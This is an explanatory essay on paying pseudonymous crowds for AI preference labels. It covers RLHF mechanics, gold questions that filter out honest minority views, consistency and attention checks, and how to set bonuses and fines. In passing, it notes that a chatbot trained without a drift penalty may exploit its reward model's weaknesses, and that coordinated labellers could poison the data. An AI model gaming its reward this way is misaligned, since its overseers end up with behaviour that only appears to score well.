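# Paying anonymous crowds to label values for AI training

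## Value labels, paid crowds and the problem of checking them

A value label is a person's recorded judgment on a question of value, usually which of two answers from an AI system is kinder, fairer or less harmful. Companies that build chatbots buy these judgments in bulk and train the chatbots on them. The labeller is the person who supplies the judgment. The payer is whoever buys it and sets the rule for payment, such as a company, a researcher or an automated protocol.

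The large AI companies mostly buy labels through firms that recruit and manage the labellers, but the technique doesn't require this. A payer could post the same questions on the open internet, let anyone answer under a pseudonym, and pay a few cents or less for each label, much as Amazon's Mechanical Turk has long done with small tasks. The payer would then have to decide which labels deserve payment, which is difficult because questions of value have no answer key.

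### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My father can't live alone any more. Do I have to take him in?" The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A dwells on what grown children owe their parents and suggests ways of making room. Answer B says that love does not oblige anyone to give up a job or a marriage, and explains how to choose a care home. A labeller reads both and clicks on one, and the label consists only of that click.

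Developers ask workers to click on the better of two answers, rather than write a better one, mostly because judging is easier than writing, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Judging is also easier than writing down in advance what a good answer would be. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Lambert says engineers use preferences when there is no right answer. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one on the screen, so both answers about the father may be poor.

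The standard way to train a chatbot on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people compare pairs of answers. Second, if several people judged the same pair, the payer combines their choices, for instance by majority. Third, engineers use the results to build a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

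The link between clicks and scores is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.449), or about 69 percent. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 percent. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

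Training uses the formula in reverse. Engineers start with the labellers' choices and look for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. If three of five labellers chose A, the best fit for that pair alone is a score difference of 0.41, which corresponds to 60 percent. But one model has to fit all the pairs at once, so it learns which features of the text go with being chosen. This lets it score answers that no labeller has seen, but it also means that a bad label harms its scoring of other pairs.

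In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, so they still depend on the labelers' choices.

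Much of the information in a labeller's judgement is lost before training. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, labellers marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the training still reduced each mark to chosen or rejected. The labeller's reasons are lost entirely. A labeller who picks answer B may reject the idea of filial duty, or may just have liked the shorter answer.

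### Why an odd answer proves nothing

A factual label, by comparison, can be checked against something other than the labellers' answers. If a payer asks five labellers whether a photograph contains a dog, and four answer "yes" and one answers "no", somebody can look at the photograph again. The picture may be blurred, or the animal may be hard to tell from a wolf, but checking it can still help the payer learn whether the label was right and something about the labeller who gave it.

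Four labellers might prefer answer A about the father while a fifth prefers answer B. The fifth may not have read either answer. They may have read both and lied because they want chatbots to talk people out of family obligations. Or they may sincerely believe, after some thought, that adult children owe their parents much less than the other four suppose. The payer receives the same click in each case and cannot tell the cases apart by rereading the answers.

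For a long time, builders of datasets avoided this problem by assuming that each item has one correct label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of disagreement over sexism in Arabic text, describes how this tradition treated disagreement as noise to be averaged away. It also lists later work that undermined the assumption, including findings that people's beliefs and identities shape what they consider offensive. People also disagree about chatbot answers for ordinary reasons that have very little to do with carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of answers on which labellers had split and sorted the causes by hand. The labellers disagreed about length, layout, taste, and whether and how the chatbot should refuse a request.

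In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a payer could spot careless labellers by their pattern of answers across many items. They considered 22 datasets and used the two public ones they could find that kept several people's answers to each question and recorded which labellers were spammers. In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's makers had marked 19 of the people (15 percent) as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their own working lives, with 40 (19 percent) marked as spammers. The researchers scored the labellers with three common filters, all of which in some way count disagreement with other labellers against a person, and removed the lowest scorers.

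The filters did badly. On the worker survey, none of them classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the three did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than a tenth of the labellers. Removing more than about 5 percent pushed the average answer away from the true average of the honest labellers, because the people removed were often honest dissenters. Most spammers had answer patterns indistinguishable from everyone else's. The minority who stood out were less random than honest people, giving nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the crowd fairly well, so a filter based on agreement scores them well.

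Two datasets are not many, and neither consists of choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Still, the researchers knew who the spammers were because the datasets' makers had identified them through quality checks that combined several sources of information, not from the pattern of labels alone. *VariErr NLI* (2024) also went beyond the labels, for the more factual task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To separate mistakes from legitimate variation, it had people explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations were valid. This is sensible, but it takes far more of a person's time than a click does, and a few cents doesn't pay for that time.

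How serious these problems are depends on what the payer wants the labels for, and Coyne distinguishes three aims. A company may want labellers to extend its own judgment to cases its staff have no time for. Then the right answer is the company's own, and it can check labels against that. But it may instead want evidence of what the public thinks, or want to give a representative group of people some real authority over how the chatbot behaves. For those two aims, Coyne argues that agreement with the company, or even among the labellers, is the wrong test, because a divided public *should* produce divided labels. These are the aims for which labels are hard to check, and they are also the ones that make an open crowd attractive.

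### What openness and pseudonyms change

Today the work usually goes to professional workforces rather than open, pseudonymous crowds. According to Lambert, these workforces produce the data for the most popular chatbots under contracts with specialist vendors. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. The practice has continued as models have improved. In the September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

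An open arrangement needs no recruiting, so anyone with a phone can take part, including people in countries and walks of life where no vendor hires. That reach could matter a great deal for questions about family duties. Open labeling is also cheaper. Lambert puts a single human preference label at around $1 or more as of 2026, and a label from an AI model at under one cent. A human label for 4 cents would be a bargain if it were equivalent to the $1 label. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. He reports that the leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

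Pseudonymity, where the payer knows a labeller only by an account or a digital wallet, also protects the labeller, because identity documents that the payer never collected cannot be stolen from it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the vendor had confirmed a security breach that may have exposed user data. A complaint summarized in the law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* alleges that the intruders took Social Security numbers, interview recordings and images of government identity documents. Pseudonymity also has a benefit specific to value labelling, because people may be franker about religion, sex or what they owe their parents when no employer can connect the answer to a name.

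The drawback is that anonymous labellers are hard to hold accountable. An employer can train a careless labeller, warn them, and finally dismiss them, which hurts because a new job is hard to find. A pseudonymous labeller who loses an account may need only a new email address. Hired labour also has failures. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which vendors did not deliver the data they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Someone paying an anonymous crowd has nobody to threaten and must rely on the payment rule alone to keep labellers honest.

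### Ten thousand pairs at four cents a label

Most of what follows uses one example. A payer has 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers about family duties, like the pair about the father, and wants five people to judge each pair. That makes 50,000 labels, which cost $2,000 at 4 cents each.

A labeller who reads both answers carefully before choosing takes 40 seconds per pair, and so finishes 90 pairs an hour and earns $3.60. One who clicks at random takes 4 seconds per pair, and so finishes 900 an hour and earns $36.

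| | Careful reading | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Labels per hour | 90 | 900 |
| Earnings per hour | $3.60 | $36 |
| Hours for all 50,000 labels | about 556 | about 56 |

For comparison, the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026, from 3,262 advertised rates. Many of those jobs call for a specialist, so the figure somewhat overstates the market rate for ordinary labeling. At that rate, the 556 hours of careful reading would cost nearly $28,000, or about 56 cents a label. The payer in the example offers a fourteenth of that, and workers who don't read earn ten times as much an hour as those who do.

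Random clicking won't show up in the results either. When five people click at random on a pair, they split three to two in 62.5 percent of cases and agree unanimously in about 6 percent. If the public is evenly divided over that pair, five careful and honest people drawn from it will produce the same figures.

Paid labellers may make no effort, use false identities, coordinate their answers or poison the data. If 70 percent of careful readers prefer answer A but half the labellers click at random, A's expected share drops to 60 percent, and the score difference that the reward model is trained to fit falls from 0.85 to 0.41. One person with five accounts can supply all five judgments on a pair, and the payer will count a single opinion as five. Coordination needs no fake accounts, because real people can agree in a group chat to always pick the first answer or to favour answers that suit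 their cause. They can also slip in poisoned labels this way, which are labels meant to plant a behaviour in the trained model.

The last problem is that labellers may shape their answers to please the payer, even if they read every word. Coyne recounts that when OpenAI selected labellers for its InstructGPT model in 2022, it used 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff. This suited OpenAI's stated aim of training the model on its researchers' preferences. But if a payer wants to know what people think about family duties and pays labellers for agreeing with its own views, the labellers will learn to guess those views.

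## Rewarding care or rewarding agreement with the payer

Payers who buy labels from strangers rely on a few standard controls. The best known is the gold question, an item mixed in with the ordinary work for which the payer has already decided the accepted answer. Labellers who miss too many of these lose a bonus or their account. Marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk also record each worker's approval rate, the share of past work that earlier payers accepted, and a payer can exclude anyone below a chosen rate. Payers can also have their own staff label some of the same items and compare answers.

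These controls work reasonably well for photographs of dogs. But suppose the payer in the family-duties example uses the pair about the father as a gold question and accepts only answer A. A labeller who picks B fails, whether they clicked without reading or thought for a minute and decided against filial duty. Approval rates have the same problem, because they combine the judgments of earlier payers, which also reflect those payers' opinions.

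### Care multiplied by likeness

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula for what a payer learns by comparing a labeller with an expert. Their imagined labeller treats a share η of the pairs with full care and tosses a coin on the rest. On any one pair, write p for the probability that the labeller, when careful, prefers the first answer, and p_e for the same probability in the expert. The likeness of their preferences on that pair is

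$$c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is 1 if both are certain to choose the same answer, 0 if either of them is evenly torn, and negative if they lean opposite ways. With c averaged over all the pairs, the chance that the two agree on a pair drawn at random is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

The agreement rate depends only on care multiplied by likeness, so it can't separate the two. A labeller who is always careful agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time if their average likeness is 0.8, and 60 percent of the time if it is 0.2. But a labeller with a likeness of 0.8 would also agree 60 percent of the time if they read only a quarter of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. A payer who knew each labeller's likeness could calculate their care from their agreement rate. But likeness depends on the labeller's opinions, which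 the payer is buying labels to learn.

### How an honest minority fails the test

Suppose 70 percent of the honest labellers broadly share the payer's outlook on family duties and match its gold answers 90 percent of the time. The other 30 percent, who are equally careful, match them 60 percent of the time. The payer asks each labeller 20 gold questions and keeps those who get at least 15 right. If each question is an independent trial with probability p of a match, the chance of passing is

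$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

| | Matches each gold answer | Passes at 15 of 20 | Passes at 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the payer's outlook | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Careful, holds the minority outlook | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 2% | 25% |

Out of 1,000 honest labellers, about 692 of the 700 in the majority pass, and about 38 of the 300 in the minority. The minority falls from 30 percent of the pool to about 5 percent, and the pool's average agreement with the payer rises from 81 to 88 percent. The payer will probably take that rise as proof that the test works. A pass mark of 12 would leave the minority at about 20 percent of the honest pool, but it would also let in a quarter of the random clickers.

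The match rates are invented, and better-chosen gold questions would do less damage. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose using only the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the human label for more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They then tested such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for study participants, and compared them with blunt instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, they compared how accurately people who passed every check and people who missed at least one answered the remaining questions. The gap was wider with the gold questions.

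That result is useful, but the "accuracy" of a preference can only mean agreement with some reference label, so a test that sorted people partly by opinion would also widen the gap. The reward model's confidence, too, comes from the choices of earlier labellers. If few of them believed in strong duties to parents, the model may assign high confidence to an answer that much of the world would reject.

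### What the labels are for

Whether losing the minority is a fault depends on which of Coyne's three aims the payer has: extension, evidence or authority. Coyne does not discuss pay, but the consequences for pay follow fairly directly.

Under extension, labellers stand in for the designers, so they should answer as they think the designers would. The designers have no reason to defer to labellers who disagree with them. A bonus for matching gold answers written by staff is then as fair as paying a translator for accuracy, but the payer should be open about what it is asking for. Coyne suggests wording such as "Which best fits company policy?", which makes clear that labellers aren't being asked for their own views.

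When labels serve as evidence, they give the designers a reason to believe something they did not already believe. That may be a fact, such as whether a chatbot's advice on a medicine dose is correct, and a payer who can establish the fact can reward people for getting it right. It may also be what a community thinks, and then agreement is the wrong test. Coyne notes that a person can supply this kind of evidence either by being good at detecting what others think or by belonging to a representative sample. A payer could check the first group's predictions against a proper opinion survey and pay for good ones. Members of a sample only need to give their own opinions, and a bonus for accuracy would lead them to guess other people's instead.

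Authority is the most demanding aim. Under it, labellers have some right to decide how the chatbot behaves because of who they are, whether or not their answers are correct by some outside standard. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and says that the group must be random or representative and that the company must agree to be bound by it. Paying for agreement corrupts the data under this aim, much as paying jurors more for the verdict the judge preferred would corrupt a jury. The payer can fairly reward attendance and attention, but not particular answers. Even with a perfect payment rule, an open crowd is at a disadvantage for this purpose, because the people who choose to label for 4 cents are neither random nor representative.

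Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard gives an answer. The question about the father looks like one of these. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to customers, so it may pay for agreement with its own view. But it can't coherently select labellers for agreement and also claim that they speak for the public. Coyne calls the mismatch between such a claim and the actual procedure "misattribution", and warns that it can make responsibility for a chatbot's harms appear to shift from the company to its labellers.

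### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI's early work followed the extension model fairly closely. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the data firm Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) defined a labeller's accuracy as agreement with the summary the researchers preferred, and reported an average of 73 percent.

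According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked chatbot answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with its researchers on the flags and on the rankings separately, and looked for an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

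A cutoff of 75 percent, or 15 out of 20, is higher than it sounds, because the researchers on the earlier summarization project agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Someone with a 73 percent chance of matching each answer gets 15 or more out of 20 in about 54 percent of attempts. So a candidate who agreed with the researchers as often as they agreed with each other would fail a strictly enforced test of that length nearly half the time. OpenAI's cutoff was not strict, and ranking general answers is a different task from comparing summaries, so this is only a rough guide to how many good candidates it may have rejected.

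Some evidence suggests that the screening did little harm. OpenAI's researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These people agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the screened group, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly. If the test had selected for a narrow outlook, the screened group would probably have agreed more often than the unscreened one. But only about 1 percent of the prompts in the comparison data used for training asked for a moral judgment, so the two groups could agree about summaries and stories and still disagree about moral questions such as whether to take in a parent.

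Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. Coyne reports that its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, chose them mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. The researchers did not consider agreement with staff when selecting workers, although workers probably picked up some of the staff's views through a shared chat channel for hard cases.

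Liu, Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe checking labels against experts' as the industry's main method of quality control today. They doubt that it works for preferences. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal checker would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to tell careful work from careless, because most of the pairs were close calls. They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

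### Learning what the payer likes

So far the minority labellers have answered honestly and lost their places, but they could instead stay by learning to predict the payer's answers. They learn a little about the payer's preferences from each rejection, and after a few dozen, its view of filial duty may be fairly easy to guess.

Disguising the gold questions makes this problem worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend that gold questions look like ordinary ones, since people behave differently on items they recognize as tests. A labeller who can spot the tests can give the payer's answer on those and their own opinion on the rest. But if the tests are well disguised, a labeller who wants the bonus has to treat every pair as a possible test, so twenty gold questions can influence the answers to all the others.

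Nobody seems to have measured this directly for paid value labels, but economists have measured a milder version, in which people guess what a researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) ran 11 standard tasks online with about 19,000 people. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, choosing between gambles and doing dull work for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less.

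The two groups' behaviour differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual variation between people. A stronger prompt told participants "You will do us a favor if you" do more or less than normal. It produced an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and more than 1 in one task. In the work task, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants as a 20 percent rise in their incentive pay. Their *Online Appendix* also reports a version that compared each person's choices with and without a prompt. In the money-sharing game, 180 of 266 people moved in the direction the researchers asked for, and only 7 moved against it.

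Other work suggests that participants' wish to please the researcher has a limited effect on experimental results. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the measured effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design normally deals with them.

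Value labelling is a harder case for two reasons. First, an experiment usually compares two groups, so a wish to please that shifts both equally cancels out. A payer who wants to know how many people favour answer A has no second group, so the whole shift stays in the data. Second, the people in these studies gained nothing by guessing what the researcher wanted, whereas a labeller facing gold questions earns money by guessing correctly. The small shifts produced by a hint alone are therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

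Payers can also influence labellers' answers without revealing their own opinion. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between clips of a self-driving car driving faster or more cautiously. Beforehand, one group of 46 had watched the car drive well, and another group of 46 had watched it drift across lanes and crash. The group that saw the crash chose caution more often. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The study concerns beliefs about the car rather than a wish to please the payer, but in paid labelling the payer writes the task introduction, which shapes both.

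### Checks that test care

If agreement is the wrong thing to reward, the payer needs another sign that a worker has read the answers. Several checks come close, but the worker's opinions can affect the results of all of them.

A comprehension question asks about the text instead of the labeller's preference. After the pair about the father, for example, the payer could ask which answer explains how to choose a care home. Other checks use damaged text. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a dataset whose makers matched answers with the wrong prompts, reversed the word order within sentences, or deleted up to a third of the characters, and expected low ratings for the result. They removed people who repeatedly failed and had others redo the work. Hardly anyone, whatever their moral outlook, would favour an answer with its words in reverse order, so these checks depend very little on opinion.

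Comprehension checks can still change which workers remain. The answer to a question such as "Which answer shows more respect for the father?" depends on the worker's values. Even a purely factual question is harder for someone reading in a second language, and in a worldwide crowd, language and views on family duty are probably correlated. Passing the check also shows only that someone read the text, and they can still choose between the answers without thinking.

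Opinion again affects who is kept, and more strongly, when the payer adds a second filter. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hostile comments about immigrants on German-language TikTok, one labeller passed the attention checks but agreed very little with the others on a more subjective question, averaging 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the qualification test, the study continued with six labellers, apparently not including this one. The labeller may have misunderstood the question or seen the comments differently. Passing the attention checks made inattention a less likely explanation.

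Quality checks can also select for confidence. Dandekar and colleagues showed people a crash beside normal driving, and a car running a red light beside one that didn't. They kept only participants who strongly preferred the good driving and reported extreme confidence. Of 259 people, 146 passed this and the other quality checks. Anyone who watched closely but never describes themselves as extremely confident would have failed.

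Repeated items avoid the payer's opinion altogether. The payer shows a labeller some pairs twice, well apart, and counts how often the two choices match. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend this over expert checks for preferences. In their model, a careful labeller gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2, where δ measures how unsettled the person's judgment is, and a careless one matches half the time by luck. The chance of a match is then

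$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The formula no longer includes the expert's preferences. At 4 cents a label, twenty repeated pairs would cost the payer 80 cents per person. But the formula multiplies care by firmness. A careful labeller with settled views (δ = 0.2) gives the same answer to a repeated pair 90 percent of the time, while an equally careful one who feels torn (δ = 0.6) does so 70 percent of the time. The settled labeller would also score 70 percent by reading only half the pairs. A bonus for consistency therefore favours people with firm convictions, though people can change their minds about family duties, sometimes within an hour. The formula also depends on careless people choosing at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading anything.

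Another approach hides the check in the way the payer produces the pairs. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, start from ChatGPT's habit of occasionally showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Nobody can plant gold questions there, since the users write the prompts. Cai and Li propose that one answer come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive people should favour the stronger model more often than not, while careless people should choose it half the time. If fully attentive people choose it with probability μ, someone with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

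$$P(\text{stronger}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time and a half-attentive user picks it 62 percent of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness from their record and estimating how attentiveness is spread across the crowd, until the estimates stabilize. The payer then drops the least attentive users.

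Cai and Li tested this on simulated users, typically 400 of them with 50 pairs each, using a reward model to represent a perfectly attentive person. They kept the top 80 percent of users and trained a chatbot on their choices. They then compared the trained chatbot with its untrained version. It won 1 to 6 percentage points more of these comparisons than a chatbot trained on everyone's choices, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. The simulation can't show what happens when attentive people disagree on principle, because all its attentive users had the preferences of a single reward model.

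A labeller's opinions affect the score through μ, which the main version of the method treats as known and the same for everyone. If the stronger model also tends to side with the grown child's freedom, a labeller who believes in strong duties to parents might read every word and still prefer its answers only 60 percent of the time. The formula would put this person's attentiveness at 0.10/0.24, or about 0.42, and the payer may well drop them. Cai and Li acknowledge that a careful user with a mild preference can look exactly like a careless one with a strong preference, and suggest grouping users or taking account of the prompts. They also suggest estimating μ from a few dozen pairs judged by engineers or language experts, which would bring the staff's tastes back into the score.

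A wider gap between the models reduces the leak, because almost everyone prefers a good answer to a very bad one, whatever their values. But a chatbot learns less from such lopsided pairs, and in Cai and Li's simulations the best results after filtering came with a moderate gap. A payer who mainly wants to protect minority views could use lopsided pairs only to test attention, but would then be paying for labels it doesn't train on.

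## Pay, effort and random checks

The checks described so far help a payer tell careful work from careless work, but they don't give workers a financial reason to be careful. At 4 cents a label, someone who clicks at random earns ten times as much an hour as someone who reads. The payer therefore has to decide how much to pay and what the payment should depend on.

### What higher pay buys

In an early test, higher pay led people to do more work, but not to do it more accurately. Mason and Watts (2009) paid people on Mechanical Turk between 1 and 10 cents a time to put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order. The cameras had taken the pictures two seconds apart, so the job was hard when traffic was slow, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's report on a talk by Watts.

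Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, because someone who gets the same fee for any acceptable answer does best to finish quickly and start another. Mason and Watts pointed to anchoring, the tendency to judge a figure against the first one seen. When they asked workers what fair pay would be, those who had earned more named higher sums, so the extra money may not have felt generous. The form of pay did matter, as paying for a completed quota of work got better results for less money than paying for each piece.

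Payers can also tie pay to quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested when this helps in a series of experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted into an article. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 regardless of what they found did equally well, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of 97 cents for those who had to earn the bonus.

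Ho and colleagues think unconditional money helped here because workers treat even a fixed fee as conditional. A payer on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work, and the worker then loses the fee and gets a lower approval rate. To test this explanation, they promised some workers the 50 cents if they found just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the rest. If the explanation is right, a fixed fee will motivate a pseudonymous labeller less, since a bad approval rate matters little to someone who can open a new account.

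The size of the bonus also mattered. Adding 5 cents to the base pay of 50 cents made little or no difference, while workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus, with diminishing returns. Yin, Chen and Sun had found no effect of size among bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents, but their base pay was 1 cent a task. Ho and colleagues suggest that even the smallest of those bonuses may have been enough to get people to make their full effort.

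Changing the bonus did have an effect. In one experiment, Yin, Chen and Sun gave each person two tasks in a row, each of which was to find five differences between two pictures. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, people's scores on the second task dropped by 0.62 differences relative to people who were offered 4 cents both times. A payer who attracts a crowd with generous rates and then cuts them may get worse work than one who paid little from the start.

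Bonuses didn't improve quality on two of the four kinds of task that Ho and colleagues tried. With handwriting, workers without a bonus already transcribed 95 percent of the words correctly, which left little room for improvement. With recordings of heavily accented speech they got only 75 percent right, but a bonus still didn't help, perhaps because they couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened. Workers who spent longer did better only on the two tasks where bonuses helped. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive, and advise payers to run a small pilot at a fixed fee to see whether quality rises with time spent.

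Other experiments also suggest that the form of pay matters. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected the effort and attention of Mechanical Turk workers. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 financial and social schemes. The two most successful tied pay to other workers' answers, and one of these docked the pay of workers who disagreed with the rest. In a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the researchers put the gain at almost half a correct answer over the control group's 2.08.

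In most of these experiments the researchers could count correct answers, but nobody can do that for preferences. Judging the pair about the father is probably effort-responsive at first, because reading both answers gives a person more to go on. After that, more thought may not change the label, or may change it without improving it. The pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend needs a measure of quality, so anyone paying for preferences would have to use a partial substitute, such as consistency on repeated pairs.

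### The price of a spot check

A payer who can't afford to examine every label can examine a random share of them and pay a bonus for those that pass. Ho and colleagues give a general condition for when a bonus makes good work worthwhile. Write c for the cost of the work to the worker, p for the base payment and b for the bonus, with H for careful work and L for careless work. Care pays if

$$c_H - c_L < p\,[P_H(\text{base}) - P_L(\text{base})] + b\,[P_H(\text{bonus}) - P_L(\text{bonus})]$$

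The left side is the extra cost of working carefully, and the right side is the extra money the worker expects to earn by doing so. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, so a check the worker doesn't expect doesn't affect their effort.

In the family-duties example, careful reading takes 36 seconds longer than random clicking. At $6 an hour, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues aimed to pay, that time is worth 6 cents. Suppose everyone gets the 4-cent fee regardless, so the first bracket is zero. The payer checks a share q of the labels and pays a bonus B for each one that passes. Careful work passes with probability 0.9 and careless work with probability 0.5. The condition becomes

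$$q \times B \times (0.9 - 0.5) \geq 6 \text{ cents}$$

If the payer checks 10 percent of the labels, B must be at least $1.50, which is more than 37 times the fee. If the payer checks half of them, the minimum falls to 30 cents. The average cost of bonuses stays the same, though, because the payer gives the smaller bonus more often. At the minimum bonus, a careful labeller receives an average of 13.5 cents per label on top of the 4-cent fee. All 50,000 labels would then cost $8,750 instead of $2,000, not counting the cost of checking.

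Even this may not be enough. The calculation values the time saved by clicking at random at $6 an hour, as if the labeller would spend it on another job. But if more pairs are available, the labeller can spend that time clicking through them too. Random clickers produce ten times as many labels as careful readers and pass more than half as often, so any bonus raises their hourly earnings by more. The payer can limit the number of labels per account, but that works only if people can't open several accounts.

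A fine works better. Suppose the payer raises the fee to 8.3 cents a label and takes back $1.67 for each failed check, still checking 10 percent of the labels. A random clicker fails a check on one label in twenty and on average loses everything they earn. A careful reader who shares the payer's outlook fails a check on one label in a hundred and keeps about 6.7 cents a label, or $6 an hour. The total cost is about $3,300, again not counting the checking.

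| Hourly earnings | Careful, matches the payer 90% | Careful, matches the payer 60% | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-cent fee only | $3.60 | $3.60 | $36.00 |
| 4-cent fee, $1.50 bonus | $15.75 | $11.70 | $103.50 |
| 8.3-cent fee, $1.67 fine | $6.00 | $1.50 | $0 |

The middle column shows why spot checks need a checkable answer. These labellers read as carefully as those in the first column, but they hold the minority outlook on family duties and match the payer's answers only 60 percent of the time. Under the fine, they earn a quarter as much as the first group for the same work. The bonus hardly rewards their care either. Honest reading raises their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, so B would have to be $6 to cover their time. If they read the pair and then give the answer they think the payer wants, they do about as well as the majority.

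One response is to choose questions whose answers can be checked later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies workers who may misreport their preferences between two chatbot answers to gain influence or money. Its method gives more weight to workers whose reports prove accurate. A platform can check accuracy because the chatbot answers concern matters such as whether a certain road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, which it can look up later in road sensor data. It can't use sensor data to check a value judgment, such as whether the father should have moved in.

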